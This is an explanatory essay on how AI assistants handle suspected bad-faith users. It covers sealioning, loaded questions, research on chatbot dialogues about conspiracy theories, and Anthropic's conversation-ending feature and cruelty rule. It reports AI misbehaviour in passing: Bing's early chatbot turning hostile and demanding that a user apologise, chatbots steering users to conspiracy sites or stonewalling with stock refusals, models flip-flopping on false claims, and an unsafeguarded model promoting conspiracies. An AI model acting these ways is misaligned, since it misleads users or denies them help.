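In practice Anthropic also uses firm rules, and some of them concern the person more than the request. Claude becomes extremely cautious after a child safety refusal, and vetted users of Mythos 5.1 get looser safeguards. Under both policies, the same words are treated differently depending on who sends them, but the model doesn't have to guess a stranger's intent, because the caution is based on what the user has already written and the vetting happens outside the chat.

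Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These provisions restrict the model whatever the user's motives are. The draft is still a proposal. Microsoft had not used it in training, and plans a revision to guide development from 2027.

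### The person or the request

The strictest way to judge a request alone is to ask only what someone could do with the reply. By that standard, the assistant should tell both users in the bomb example the volume, because 4.2 cubic metres is the same harmless number in either case. OpenAI's rule on illicit intent leads to a different answer. OpenAI's training method can accommodate this rule because the model reasons from written policies, which can mention what the user has said, but the model is then judging more than the reply.

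Judging the request rather than the user's motives has several advantages. OpenAI admits that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use", or what safeguards exist elsewhere, but the assistant does know what it is about to write. A rule about what replies may contain treats everyone who sends the same words alike, so a user's dialect, politics or stated nationality can't count against her, and she gains nothing by lying. She can also dispute a mistake about her words more easily than one about her motives.

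This approach is weak because the meaning of a request often depends on who makes it. A list of hardware shops is normally a very safe reply, but it may be dangerous if the user has just lost his job and wants a rope, because he may be suicidal. A man who asks how to find a woman's new address might be a process server or an old friend, but if he has mentioned that she blocked his number, he may be trying to harass her. Ignoring these facts would make an assistant more dangerous without making it meaningfully fairer. Judging the person can also help honest users, as when a hospital verifies its staff so that an assistant can tell them more.

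These arguments support using facts about the person, but not guessing at their character. The man who wants the address disclosed his situation himself, and the hospital checked its employees. Neither case resembles deciding that a user is probably a troll because of how he phrases his questions.

An assistant can combine the two approaches fairly well by taking them in order. It can first consider what harm its reply could do in the hands of the people likely to send such a request. If the harm is grave, it leaves out the harmful detail, whatever the user says about himself. Otherwise, it can use what he has said to work out what help he needs, and refuse to help with any harmful plan he has announced. The assistant then has little need to rely on suspicions based on tone or repetition, except in intermediate cases where the two possible harms are closer in size.

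Even with this order, withholding help from people who announce bad plans teaches them to stop announcing them. Over time, the users who still disclose their plans will increasingly be careless, joking or in distress, and those in distress may need help the most. OpenAI's reply to the user who wants to shoot someone handles this reasonably well, because it gives him a reason to keep talking. A curt refusal would teach him to leave out his intent next time, and the assistant would lose what is probably its best evidence of it.

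## How to reply when bad faith is suspected

An assistant that suspects bad faith can reply in several ways before it needs to consider ending the conversation. The table lists seven, roughly from mildest to most severe. The examples involve a user who keeps questioning the safety of statins and another who wants an Instagram account that imitates a famous singer.

| Reply | What the assistant might write |
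|---|---|
| Answer in full, once | "Serious muscle damage is rare. Here are the best figures and where they come from." |
| Refer back, and add only what is new | "Those figures still stand. You're right to ask who paid for the trials, so here is what I know about that." |
| Ask what would change the user's mind | "What sort of study would you find convincing?" |
| Correct a loaded premise | "Doctors aren't hiding the risk. It's in the leaflet that comes with the tablets." |
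| Help with the harmless part | "I can explain how parody accounts label themselves. I've left out messages to fans." |
| State a limit | "I won't write messages that ask her fans for money." |
| Describe the pattern | "I've answered this three times, and my answer hasn't changed. Which part is unclear?" |

The assistant doesn't have to try them in order. A loaded question may need correcting in the first reply, and most conversations never need the last two.

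### Answering a repeated question

The assistant's first answer should be as good as one it would give to someone it trusted completely. This gives a sincere user what he asked for and makes it hard for a sealion to claim he never received an accurate answer. The usual mistake is to write too much. Citing eight studies gives a sealion more to query and a frightened patient more to worry about, so the best two are generally enough.

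If the user repeats the question unchanged, the assistant should first check whether it answered it. If it did, it can point to the answer and repeat the conclusion in a sentence. This helps a user who skimmed, but not one who didn't understand. The tenant who is learning English, for example, needs simpler words, such as "Yes, if the flat is clean and you owe no rent".

Referring back to an earlier answer also gives a sealion little new to attack. If the assistant rewrites its answer each time, the wording varies, and the sealion can present the differences as contradictions, which they sometimes are. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which some models swung between accepting and rejecting the same false statement.

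Asking a user what would change his mind is useful when he has rejected good evidence without saying why. A sincere sceptic can often name something, so the assistant knows what evidence to look for. A sealion has to either commit to a standard of evidence or visibly decline to.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of question can also get people to reconsider. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that asked believers in conspiracy theories to reflect on their own uncertainties. They instructed it to be "friendly, curious, and humble" and to point out possible contradictions gently (*Instructions to “street epistemologist” chatbot*). Believers were less convinced of their theories afterwards. But so were people who reflected on their beliefs without a chatbot, so the reflection may matter more than the conversation.

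Asking what evidence a user would accept can easily sound like a trap, and a frightened user may not know. The assistant should ask only once, after giving its own answer, and drop the question if the user doesn't respond.

### Patience with people who seem immovable

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that careful answers can be worth giving to someone whose mind seems closed. It reports two experiments with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

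Each participant described a theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the belief, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some participants then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which had instructions to talk them out of the belief by addressing their particular evidence. The others discussed an unrelated topic with it. The conversations averaged about eight minutes, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

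In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. About 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. When the researchers contacted them again after ten days and two months, they found no significant return to the old beliefs. The difference in the second experiment was 12.3 points. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

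These figures come from the original paper, which contained errors. In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added faulty rows to the public dataset. Their corrected data, posted in September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reduce the main sample from 2,190 people to 2,044 and still show an average drop of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

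Related studies found similar results. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations that checked their specific claims lowered their confidence in those claims more than a plain statement that the claims were false. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extended the method to much older prejudices. The effect also doesn't seem to depend on whether people think they are talking to a machine or a person (Dolan, 2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*).

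Still, a 20% drop leaves most people believing. In the original study, belief fell by only about 6 points among those who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. All the participants had agreed to take part, stated a belief they apparently held, and stayed to discuss it. A troll does none of these things, so the experiments provide little evidence about people who really are in bad faith. But the experiments do show that someone who looks closed to argument may not be, which is a good reason to answer them properly before concluding that they don't want an answer.

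The same method can also mislead people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered their belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued for it. When the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed at about 11.

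A user's change of mind doesn't prove that a reply was good. The models in these experiments were also instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant, which can supply the evidence and leave the user to decide what to do with it.

### Loaded questions

The question "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" assumes that the CIA killed him, which the user may never have considered doubting. For *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) put questions like this to seven chatbots between October and December 2024. They wrote as someone "casually curious". FitzGerald's example is a person who has heard a friend mention the Kennedy assassination at a barbecue. They asked 5 to 15 questions, some neutral and some loaded, about each of nine conspiracy theories.

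The chatbots countered conspiracy theories with facts slightly more often when the question was loaded (78% of replies) than when it was neutral (73%). Perplexity did best. Grok-2 Mini's "Fun Mode" did worst, joking about whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election and sending people who asked about 9/11 to conspiracy websites. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 36 questions with a stock reply that it couldn't help and suggested a Google search.

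All of these models are now obsolete, and the researchers didn't test how the chatbots respond to follow-up pressure. The audit is more useful for the kinds of failure it identifies than for its ranking of products.

One of those failures is "bothsidesing", or presenting a conspiracy theory as an equal alternative to the established account. The chatbots did this most with the Kennedy assassination. FitzGerald and colleagues criticise a reply that mentioned the CIA before it named Lee Harvey Oswald, even though it went on to say that there was no concrete evidence of CIA involvement. This seems a little harsh, because someone who asks about the CIA needs an answer that discusses it, but the criticism of the order is fair. The reply could have opened with the official inquiry's finding that Oswald acted alone, and then explained why people suspected the CIA.

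A short correction lets a sincere user drop a mistaken assumption without embarrassment, and avoids giving a dishonest user a reply that accepts the assumption. The correction shouldn't become a rebuke. When asked who had told the Secret Service to allow the attempt on Trump's life, Perplexity replied that it "must firmly correct a misconception in your query". It was right about the facts, but a curious user might have felt told off.

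The assistant can also be wrong, especially about recent events, so it should search before correcting a premise just because it doesn't recognise it. It also shouldn't try to correct opinions. For example, a man who wants his town to take no more refugees hasn't made a factual error by asking what the council spends on them.

FitzGerald and colleagues want chatbots to recognise conspiracist styles of questioning on any topic and respond firmly. This approach would need no list of forbidden theories, but chatbots would also respond firmly to a twelve-year-old who wonders why the flag moved on the Moon. Checking whether the question's premise is true also works on any topic, and doesn't depend on how the question sounds.

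### Partial help and clear limits

When part of a request is harmful, the assistant can help with the rest, as with the marketing student's parody account. Users seem to prefer this to an outright refusal.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave 480 Americans a question to ask and a motive for asking it. One question requested classic jokes, either for a light-hearted book or to rework into something offensive. Participants then rated a prewritten reply in one of five styles:

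- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered related information
- "partial compliance", which gave general information without usable detail
- a full answer

Participants liked full answers best, whatever motive they were assigned. Partial compliance lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The other two kinds of refusal fell in between. The assigned motive hardly affected the ratings, so dishonest users will probably prefer the same style as honest ones. However, participants were only playing a role, and they saw single replies instead of whole conversations.

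Partial compliance, as the researchers define it, could mislead an honest user into thinking they have the whole answer. The assistant appears to cooperate but gives a reply that is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and never discloses that it is holding anything back. If the woman who took her blood-pressure tablets twice got a vague paragraph about following the label, she might conclude there was nothing more to know.

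The assistant should therefore say what it has left out, in a phrase if possible. It may lose some goodwill by doing so, since participants preferred the vague reply to open refusals. But the experiment didn't test a reply with the same general information and an acknowledgment of the omission, so nobody knows how much it would lose.

User satisfaction is a poor guide to how an assistant should reply. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people correct and invented answers, and most of them also saw refusals. Participants found invented answers more satisfying than refusals, even though they recognised that the invented answers were less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied only when refusals were rare. Those refusals were due to missing or conflicting information, so the result may not apply to harmful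 requests, but it suggests that repeating an explanation does little good.

If the assistant won't help at all, it should give an honest reason that doesn't accuse the user. Saying it can't do the task sounds gentle, but is a lie if it could. Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested called the request wrong, which blames a user who may have done nothing wrong.

The assistant could give the self-described nurse a reason that applies to everyone: "I don't give out fatal doses, because I can't check who's asking." A real nurse would learn that the assistant isn't judging her and that she should ask a pharmacist, while a poisoner would learn that a better story won't help, as long as the assistant doesn't then give in to one. The refusal should also be narrow. If the assistant refused to discuss sedatives at all, it couldn't tell either of them the signs of an overdose, and knowing those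 signs might save someone's life.

One sentence is usually enough to explain a limit. A long explanation of exactly where the limit lies can help someone who wants to get around it, and can read like a lecture to anyone else.

### Describing the pattern

An assistant can say "I've answered this three times" without knowing why the user keeps asking. A sincere user can then explain what the answers missed, while a sealion gets no accusation to take offense at and no new claims to dispute.

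When an assistant describes a user's behavior, the description has to be accurate and should be relevant. If the user asked about three different claims in the same words, an assistant that says he repeated his question is wrong, and he has good reason to be annoyed. If an autistic man asks many questions about how to take his tablet with food and makes progress with each one, there is no point in remarking on how many he has asked.

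Even an accurate remark can sound like a reproach. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) reports how people reacted to a chatbot that challenged their choices. One felt "shamed", and another, who had asked about a purchase, "did not need a lesson on spending". An assistant that points out that users are repeating themselves should also suggest a next step, such as saying which part is unclear to them. If it has no next step to suggest, "My answer is the same as before" is kinder than telling them how many times they have asked.

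### Two users, nearly the same messages

Suppose one user is a sealion who wants to wear the assistant down, and another is the patient who took his first statin this morning. Neither says why he is asking. The table shows how one set of replies could serve both.

| Message | From the sealion | From the patient | Reply to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for evidence that statins seldom cause serious muscle damage | Asks the same | Cites a 2016 review in *The Lancet*, which estimated that treating 10,000 people for five years causes about five cases |
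| 2 | Objects that drug companies paid for the trials | Asks whether drug companies paid for the trials | Says that they paid for many of them. Adds a small trial funded by the British Heart Foundation, in which people who had given up statins felt nearly as bad on dummy tablets, and points out that it was too small to measure rare damage |
| 3 | Says he still hasn't seen any evidence | Says he still hasn't seen anything that settles it | Points back to the review and the trial in a sentence. Asks whether he doubts the figures or is wondering about his own risk |
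| 4 | Asks again what the evidence is | Asks again what the evidence is | Says that the evidence is the same as before, and offers to look at any study he has in mind. Adds that anyone taking a statin who has severe muscle pain, weakness or dark urine should get medical help promptly |

The replies to the first two messages would suit anyone. The point about funding is good no matter who makes it, and the assistant answers it with new evidence while admitting what that evidence can't show.

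The question in the third reply matters most to the patient because it gives him an easy way to say that he is worried about himself. The sealion can ignore it or invent an answer, and gains nothing either way. It would have been better to end the first reply by asking whether the user was taking a statin himself. That might have spared the patient two rounds of trial data, and would have given the sealion nothing extra.

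By the fourth message, the assistant has stopped arguing but is still helping. A user who is sealioning has received two pieces of evidence, a short refusal to repeat them, and some safety advice he doesn't need. If he is actually a patient, that advice has told him which symptoms are urgent, even though he never said he was taking the drug.

One reply is no longer enough when a user says something about himself. If the patient writes that his legs ache, the assistant should stop discussing the trials and ask how bad the pain is and when it started. The sealion could write the same thing as a joke, but the assistant should still take it seriously, because someone with aching legs might need a doctor and responding to a false report takes only a few sentences.

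A shared reply works here because accurate information about statins, unlike a fatal dose, is safe in anyone's hands.

### Legitimacy, quotation and candour

A serious reply from a chatbot in a private conversation does not by itself make a bad question look respectable, since a chatbot will answer questions about almost anything. Some people object that it does, and their objection is reasonable when a famous scientist agrees to share a stage with a crank, because the invitation suggests that there are two sides worth hearing. The content of a chatbot's reply can still lend a theory legitimacy, for example if it lists rival explanations without indicating which is true. Declining to answer is also risky, because a user whom Gemini sent to a search engine might have found the conspiracy theorists first.

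A dishonest user can also quote any reply out of context. He can crop "Drug companies paid for many of the trials" out of a careful paragraph and post it as an admission. The quoted statement would be true but could still mislead. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that even when they restricted GPT-4o to accurate arguments, it could raise belief in conspiracy theories somewhat, apparently by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

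The assistant can make its replies harder to quote out of context by keeping a concession and its conclusion in one sentence: "Drug companies paid for many of the statin trials, but a trial they didn't pay for also found that most side effects appeared when people took a placebo." It can also avoid polite openings such as "You raise a valid concern" when the concern isn't valid. A determined person can still edit any reply to mislead, but refusing to answer wouldn't solve the problem. A screenshot of a chatbot calling someone a troll for asking about his medicine would probably spread further than anything it could say about statins.

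Avoiding any mention of a tactic can be dishonest. If a user asks "Do you think I'm arguing in good faith?", an assistant that suspects he isn't shouldn't say that it has no doubts. It can reply that it isn't sure, because he has asked twice for independent evidence without commenting on the trial it cited.

An assistant should sometimes name the tactic outright. If a woman pastes in forty messages from a stranger and asks whether he is sealioning her, the assistant can explain the term and say how well the messages fit it. If a user writes "I'm only winding you up", the assistant can take him at his word. Neither case requires the assistant to guess at the user's motive.

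### Public threads

Many readers of a public thread will see only one post. "See my earlier answer" is therefore a poor reply, and "I've answered this three times" may look evasive to someone who has just arrived. The assistant should repeat its conclusion in a sentence and link to the evidence.

Suppose someone in a campaign's online group writes that he supports the candidate but worries that donations are being wasted on a hopeless race, and asks a bot whether he is right. He might be a worried donor or, like the aide in New Hampshire, someone working for the other side. The bot can give the latest polls and say how uncertain they are. This helps a real donor judge whether to worry, and it tests a concern troll's claim in front of the people he hoped to discourage. If the polls do show a hopeless race, the bot should say so, even though a troll would want that answer.

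Some evidence suggests that correcting people can affect what they would say in public. In their last experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about a conspiracy theory before and after discussing it with one of four AI models. When the model argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. On average, people became less willing to spread the theory even when their own belief hadn't fallen. Models that argued for the theory had much less effect on what people would post. The posts were mock posts and the conversations were private, so the experiment didn't test what onlookers would learn from a public argument.

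Onlookers will also differ in whether they trust the reply. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), Americans used ChatGPT to check climate claims. How credible they found the answers depended mainly on their own characteristics, such as how far they already accepted the scientific consensus. A bot shouldn't expect one well-written post to win over the people in a hostile thread.

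A false accusation of bad faith does more damage in public, because it attaches to a named account and strangers may join in. An assistant may also be more tempted to expose a tactic there, since onlookers might otherwise mistake persistence for a strong case. It can usually give onlookers what they need by pointing to the record instead, with a reply such as "The independent trial you asked for is linked above," so that they can follow the link and judge for themselves.

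When a bot keeps answering the same question in public, it may also spread the question, because many platforms promote posts that attract replies. The bot should respond to new points and ignore repeated ones, which it can do in a thread without shutting anyone out.

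## When to end a conversation or restrict an account

An assistant can end a conversation, and the company that runs the assistant can suspend the user's account. Companies mostly use these measures against abuse and persistent harmful requests. People who send abuse usually don't hide their intent, so ending a conversation is rarely a response to bad faith as such.

### Early chatbots

In *#MeToo Alexa* (2018), Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser tested how chatbots and voice assistants reacted to bullying and sexual harassment. Commercial assistants mostly avoided answering, and chatbots with hand-written rules often deflected. Systems that had learned from data were often incoherent, and they sometimes seemed to flirt or responded aggressively. These included the researchers' own system, which they had trained on clean data, so filtering the training data evidently wasn't enough to prevent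 this.

In 2019 Cercas Curry and Rieser asked crowdworkers to rate how appropriate various replies to abuse were. Polite refusals consistently scored well, while ratings of some other replies depended on the rater's age and the severity of the abuse. The raters were onlookers, so the study doesn't show which reply is most likely to make an abusive user stop.

In February 2023, Microsoft limited each conversation with its Bing chatbot to five exchanges. In some long early chats, the chatbot had become hostile, and it had told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the model. The chatbot also began ending some conversations itself, with a stock reply that it preferred not to continue.

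The five-exchange limit required no judgement of anyone's motives, but it cut off honest users. The patient who asks about statins four times would have had one question left. Letting the chatbot decide when to end a conversation had a different problem, because a model may end one when it is wrong and leave the user unable to correct it. In one widely shared exchange, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and told the user who corrected it to apologise, drop the argument, or start a new chat with a better attitude.

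### How Claude ends a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps.

1. A user persistently makes harmful requests or abuses the model.
2. Claude refuses and tries to redirect the conversation to something productive. It has to try more than once.
3. If those attempts fail and there is no hope of a productive exchange left, Claude may end the chat as a last resort. It may also end a chat because the user explicitly asks it to.
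4. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.
5. The user can't send new messages in the ended chat, but can start another immediately, continue any other chat, or send feedback. The user can also edit an earlier message in the ended chat and carry on from there.

The exception in step 4 matters because people in a crisis can be very unpleasant. The assistant should not end the conversation with a man who swears at it each time it suggests a helpline, or with the user who wrote that he wanted to shoot someone. A troll could fake a crisis to keep the chat open, but would gain only a few more replies.

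Users can still edit earlier messages after a chat ends, which protects their work. A novelist who has spent 200 messages on a plot and then lost her temper can go back to the message before the quarrel. But someone who wants dangerous help can also go back, to the point where Claude seemed most likely to give it, and try another wording. This makes ending a chat a weak defence against misuse. Claude has already withheld the harmful answer by refusing, so ending the chat adds little protection for other people.

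Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how often Claude ends a conversation it shouldn't. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the company had published no figures on how often the conversation-ending feature is used. When a journalist tried to trigger it for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, Claude kept chatting. This fits Anthropic's statement that the vast majority of users will never notice the feature, but it is only one person's attempt.

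### The possible welfare of the model

Anthropic developed the feature mainly in case its models have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. The company says it is highly uncertain whether they do, and presents the feature as a precaution with little downside.

The evidence comes from pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4. The model showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content. In simulations, it tended to end harmful conversations when it could. These behaviours appeared mostly when users persisted after the model had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them.

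These findings are weak evidence that the model feels anything. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so it might well avoid them even if it had no experiences, and it might express distress because people do so in the text it learned from. But the findings show which conversations the model would leave if it could, which is useful to know if its preferences matter.

A precaution against an unlikely harm can be justified if the precaution itself does little harm. Goa reports that Kyle Fish, a researcher at Anthropic, put the probability that Claude is conscious at 15% in 2025. If there is a 15% chance that sustained abuse would do the model 10 units of harm, the expected harm is 1.5 units. Ending an abusive chat would then be justified if it did the user 1 unit of harm, since he can start another at once, but suspending his account would not be if that did him 100 units of harm.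 At a probability of 1%, the expected harm to the model would be only 0.1 units, so even ending the chat wouldn't be justified on these grounds.

The harm values are invented, and the 15% is probably too high for this purpose, since even a conscious model might not mind insults. Still, the argument is a much stronger case for letting a model leave a conversation than for punishing the user.

### The rule against cruelty

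On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a rule against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", which took effect on 12 November. Goa quotes the company as saying the rule is for extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The rule exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in fiction, and testing or research on models.

The announcement came days after an outcry over a project called the AI Torture Chamber, which steers language models into strongly negative states and records what they write. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) describes one of the project's experiments, in which a small Alibaba model running on a MacBook wrote, "I'm broken and I don't know if I can handle it." Anthropic didn't mention the project, and its rule wouldn't cover that experiment, which used another company's model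 on a private computer.

SmarterArticles suggests three parties the rule might protect: the model, the user whose habits it might shape, and everyone else, including people the user talks to later and future models trained on records of these conversations. A commenter on *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (CubicleZombie, 2026), a post on the technology site Slashdot, similarly argued that cruel data could make models cruel. Another suggested that Anthropic wanted to save computing power, and someone replied that excessively nice users can waste just as much.

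The Slashdot post also summarises critics' objections that the rule treats software as a person, encourages unhealthy emotional attachment to it, and restricts how customers may use a product they have paid for. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* mocks the company for being outraged at a chatbot typing "Ow". Goa names Pope Leo XIV and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, among those who reject the idea that AI could be conscious.

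The worry about attachment seems reasonable, since a user who already believes Claude is a suffering friend might take the rule as confirmation. The objection about paying customers is weaker against a rule that exempts complaints, criticism and fiction, because it is hard to name a normal use of the product that such a rule would prevent.

The rule is also harder to apply than the trigger for ending a chat. A reader can tell from the transcript whether abuse was sustained, but whether it was "needless" depends on why the user did it. Someone testing how Claude copes with cruelty may send the same messages as someone who enjoys being cruel, and may not announce the test because that could change the result. Ending one of the tester's chats would be a small mistake, but it would be serious for the company to take away his account.

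### Swearing and frustration

A rule that treated insults as a sign of bad faith would catch many honest people. In November 2026, a company called Searchable published an analysis of messages that Americans had sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over the previous year. The analysis covered 8 million messages that users had shared voluntarily, according to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* reports that 33% of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot. Of every 10,000 words, 19.1 were derogatory.

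According to *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), 52% of the hostile messages were reactions to a chatbot that had ignored instructions, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% followed a lecture or a refusal on safety grounds. These users were complaining, rudely but sincerely, that the chatbot had let them down. The remaining 40% may include both trolls and people having a bad day.

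Suppose that one user in 1,000 is cruel to chatbots for no reason, that all of these users swear, and that a third of all users swear at some point in a year. Then only about one in 330 users who swear is cruel for no reason. An assistant therefore needs to look for much more than bad language, as Anthropic's word "sustained" requires.

Users who insulted the chatbot got their problem solved 24% of the time, compared with 35% for those who didn't. Searchable's chief executive, Chris Donnelly, supports Anthropic's rule and thinks it will help users get better results. But the figures don't show that insults make chatbots perform worse, because people are more likely to swear when a problem is hard and several attempts have already failed, and those problems might have remained unsolved anyway.

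The share of users who swear also depends on how researchers measure it. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* covers a separate survey in which nearly 70% of users admitted to swearing at chatbots out of frustration. People who volunteer their messages for research may be politer than average or leave out their worst conversations.

When a programmer writes "you useless piece of junk, you deleted the wrong file", the assistant can briefly acknowledge the mistake and should then help recover the file. Asking him to be polite first would delay the help that is most likely to calm him down.

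### Whether sealioning alone is enough

A user who politely asks for the same evidence about statins twelve times doesn't meet Anthropic's conditions for ending a chat. The exchange may have no hope of being productive, but the user hasn't made a harmful request or abused anyone. Anthropic also expects almost no users to have a chat ended, "even when discussing highly controversial issues".

Anthropic's conditions seem right on this point. With brushing off an honest user set at 10 units of harm and answering a sealion at 1, the threshold for a brush-off was about 91%. Ending the chat is harsher, so suppose it does 20 units of harm to an honest user. It also achieves less than it seems to, because a sealion can open a new chat. If half of them do, ending the chat prevents only half a unit of harm on average. The assistant should then end it only if

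$$p > \frac{20}{20 + 0.5} \approx 0.98.$$

An assistant that sees only polite, repeated questions will rarely be 98% sure that the user isn't a frightened patient. Even if the user admits that he is only trying to provoke the assistant, it can reply in one sentence instead of ending the chat. Ending it might please him more, since he could post the closing notice as proof that the assistant had run out of arguments.

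Tedium is a weaker reason for a model to end a conversation than for a person to do so. People may walk away from a tedious conversation without accusing anybody of anything, but they usually leave because they have other things to do, and answering a sealion doesn't keep a model from its other users. Tedium might also matter if models have welfare, but Anthropic's evidence concerns harmful requests and abuse. If the worry is expense, a usage cap is enough, and it can be set high enough that few honest users ever reach it, unlike Bing's limit of five exchanges.

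But if the user also starts threatening Claude or demanding degrading material about a real person, and continues after several attempts to redirect him, Claude may end the chat because of that behaviour. His earlier questions about statins needn't count against him.

### Leaving a chat and sanctioning a user

Press reports disagreed about whether someone could lose an account for being cruel to Claude. The Slashdot post said repeated cruelty could lead to account restrictions. In *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, Sood (2026) wrote that the policy doesn't explicitly mention bans for cruelty. Sood also cited a reply on X from Edwin of Claudedevs, who said ending conversations would remain the primary response.

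Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to restrict an account for cruelty, even if it seldom intends to. The policy's prohibition on cruelty doesn't mention a penalty, but it applies to all users, and Anthropic may warn anyone it suspects of violating the policy, or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" their access. The policy also covers developers and businesses, whereas Anthropic introduced the conversation-ending feature only in its consumer apps. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes the usage policy part of each consumer's contract with the company.

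The two measures differ in almost every way that matters to a user.

| | Claude ends a chat | Anthropic restricts an account |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The model, mainly on the basis of one conversation | The company, which monitors use of its services |
| What the user loses | The ability to add to that chat | Some or all access to Claude |
| Starting again | Possible at once | After a ban, using another account is a further violation |
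| Objecting | Send feedback, or simply open a new chat | Ask the company to reverse its decision |

Users have little need to appeal when a chat is wrongly ended, because they can start another. But a wrongly suspended user may lose months of saved work and a service they rely on for their job. They need to know which rule they allegedly broke and in which conversation, and they need a person to hear their side. Anthropic has an appeals form for disabled accounts, but it helps much less if the user doesn't know what they are appealing against.

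Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes a system in which rules and thresholds trigger automatic actions, while people audit the system and decide borderline cases. Cruelty that seems purposeless is nearly always a borderline case, because a classifier that counts insults can't detect that a user was rehearsing a scene for a play. A warning would be a sensible first step because it gives the user a chance to explain. Similarly, because honest researchers' requests often set off filters, the policy doesn't treat a blocked request by itself as a violation.

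Suspending an account makes the most sense when the user is a danger to other people and the company has evidence that the model lacks. Suppose someone asks what dose of a drug is fatal in six separate chats, as a nurse, a novelist, a vet, a student, a carer and a toxicologist. In each chat the model sees one plausible story and should withhold the dose anyway. The company can see all six chats. An honest person might conceivably have sent them, but the possible harm is grave enough to justify at least limiting the account while someone reviews it.

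Ended chats alone are poor evidence for suspending an account. If Claude mistakes a tester for a bully and ends three of his chats, a monitoring system that treats those endings as proof of sustained cruelty counts the same mistake three times. An ended chat should only be a reason to review the account, and the reviewer should base the decision on what the user wrote.
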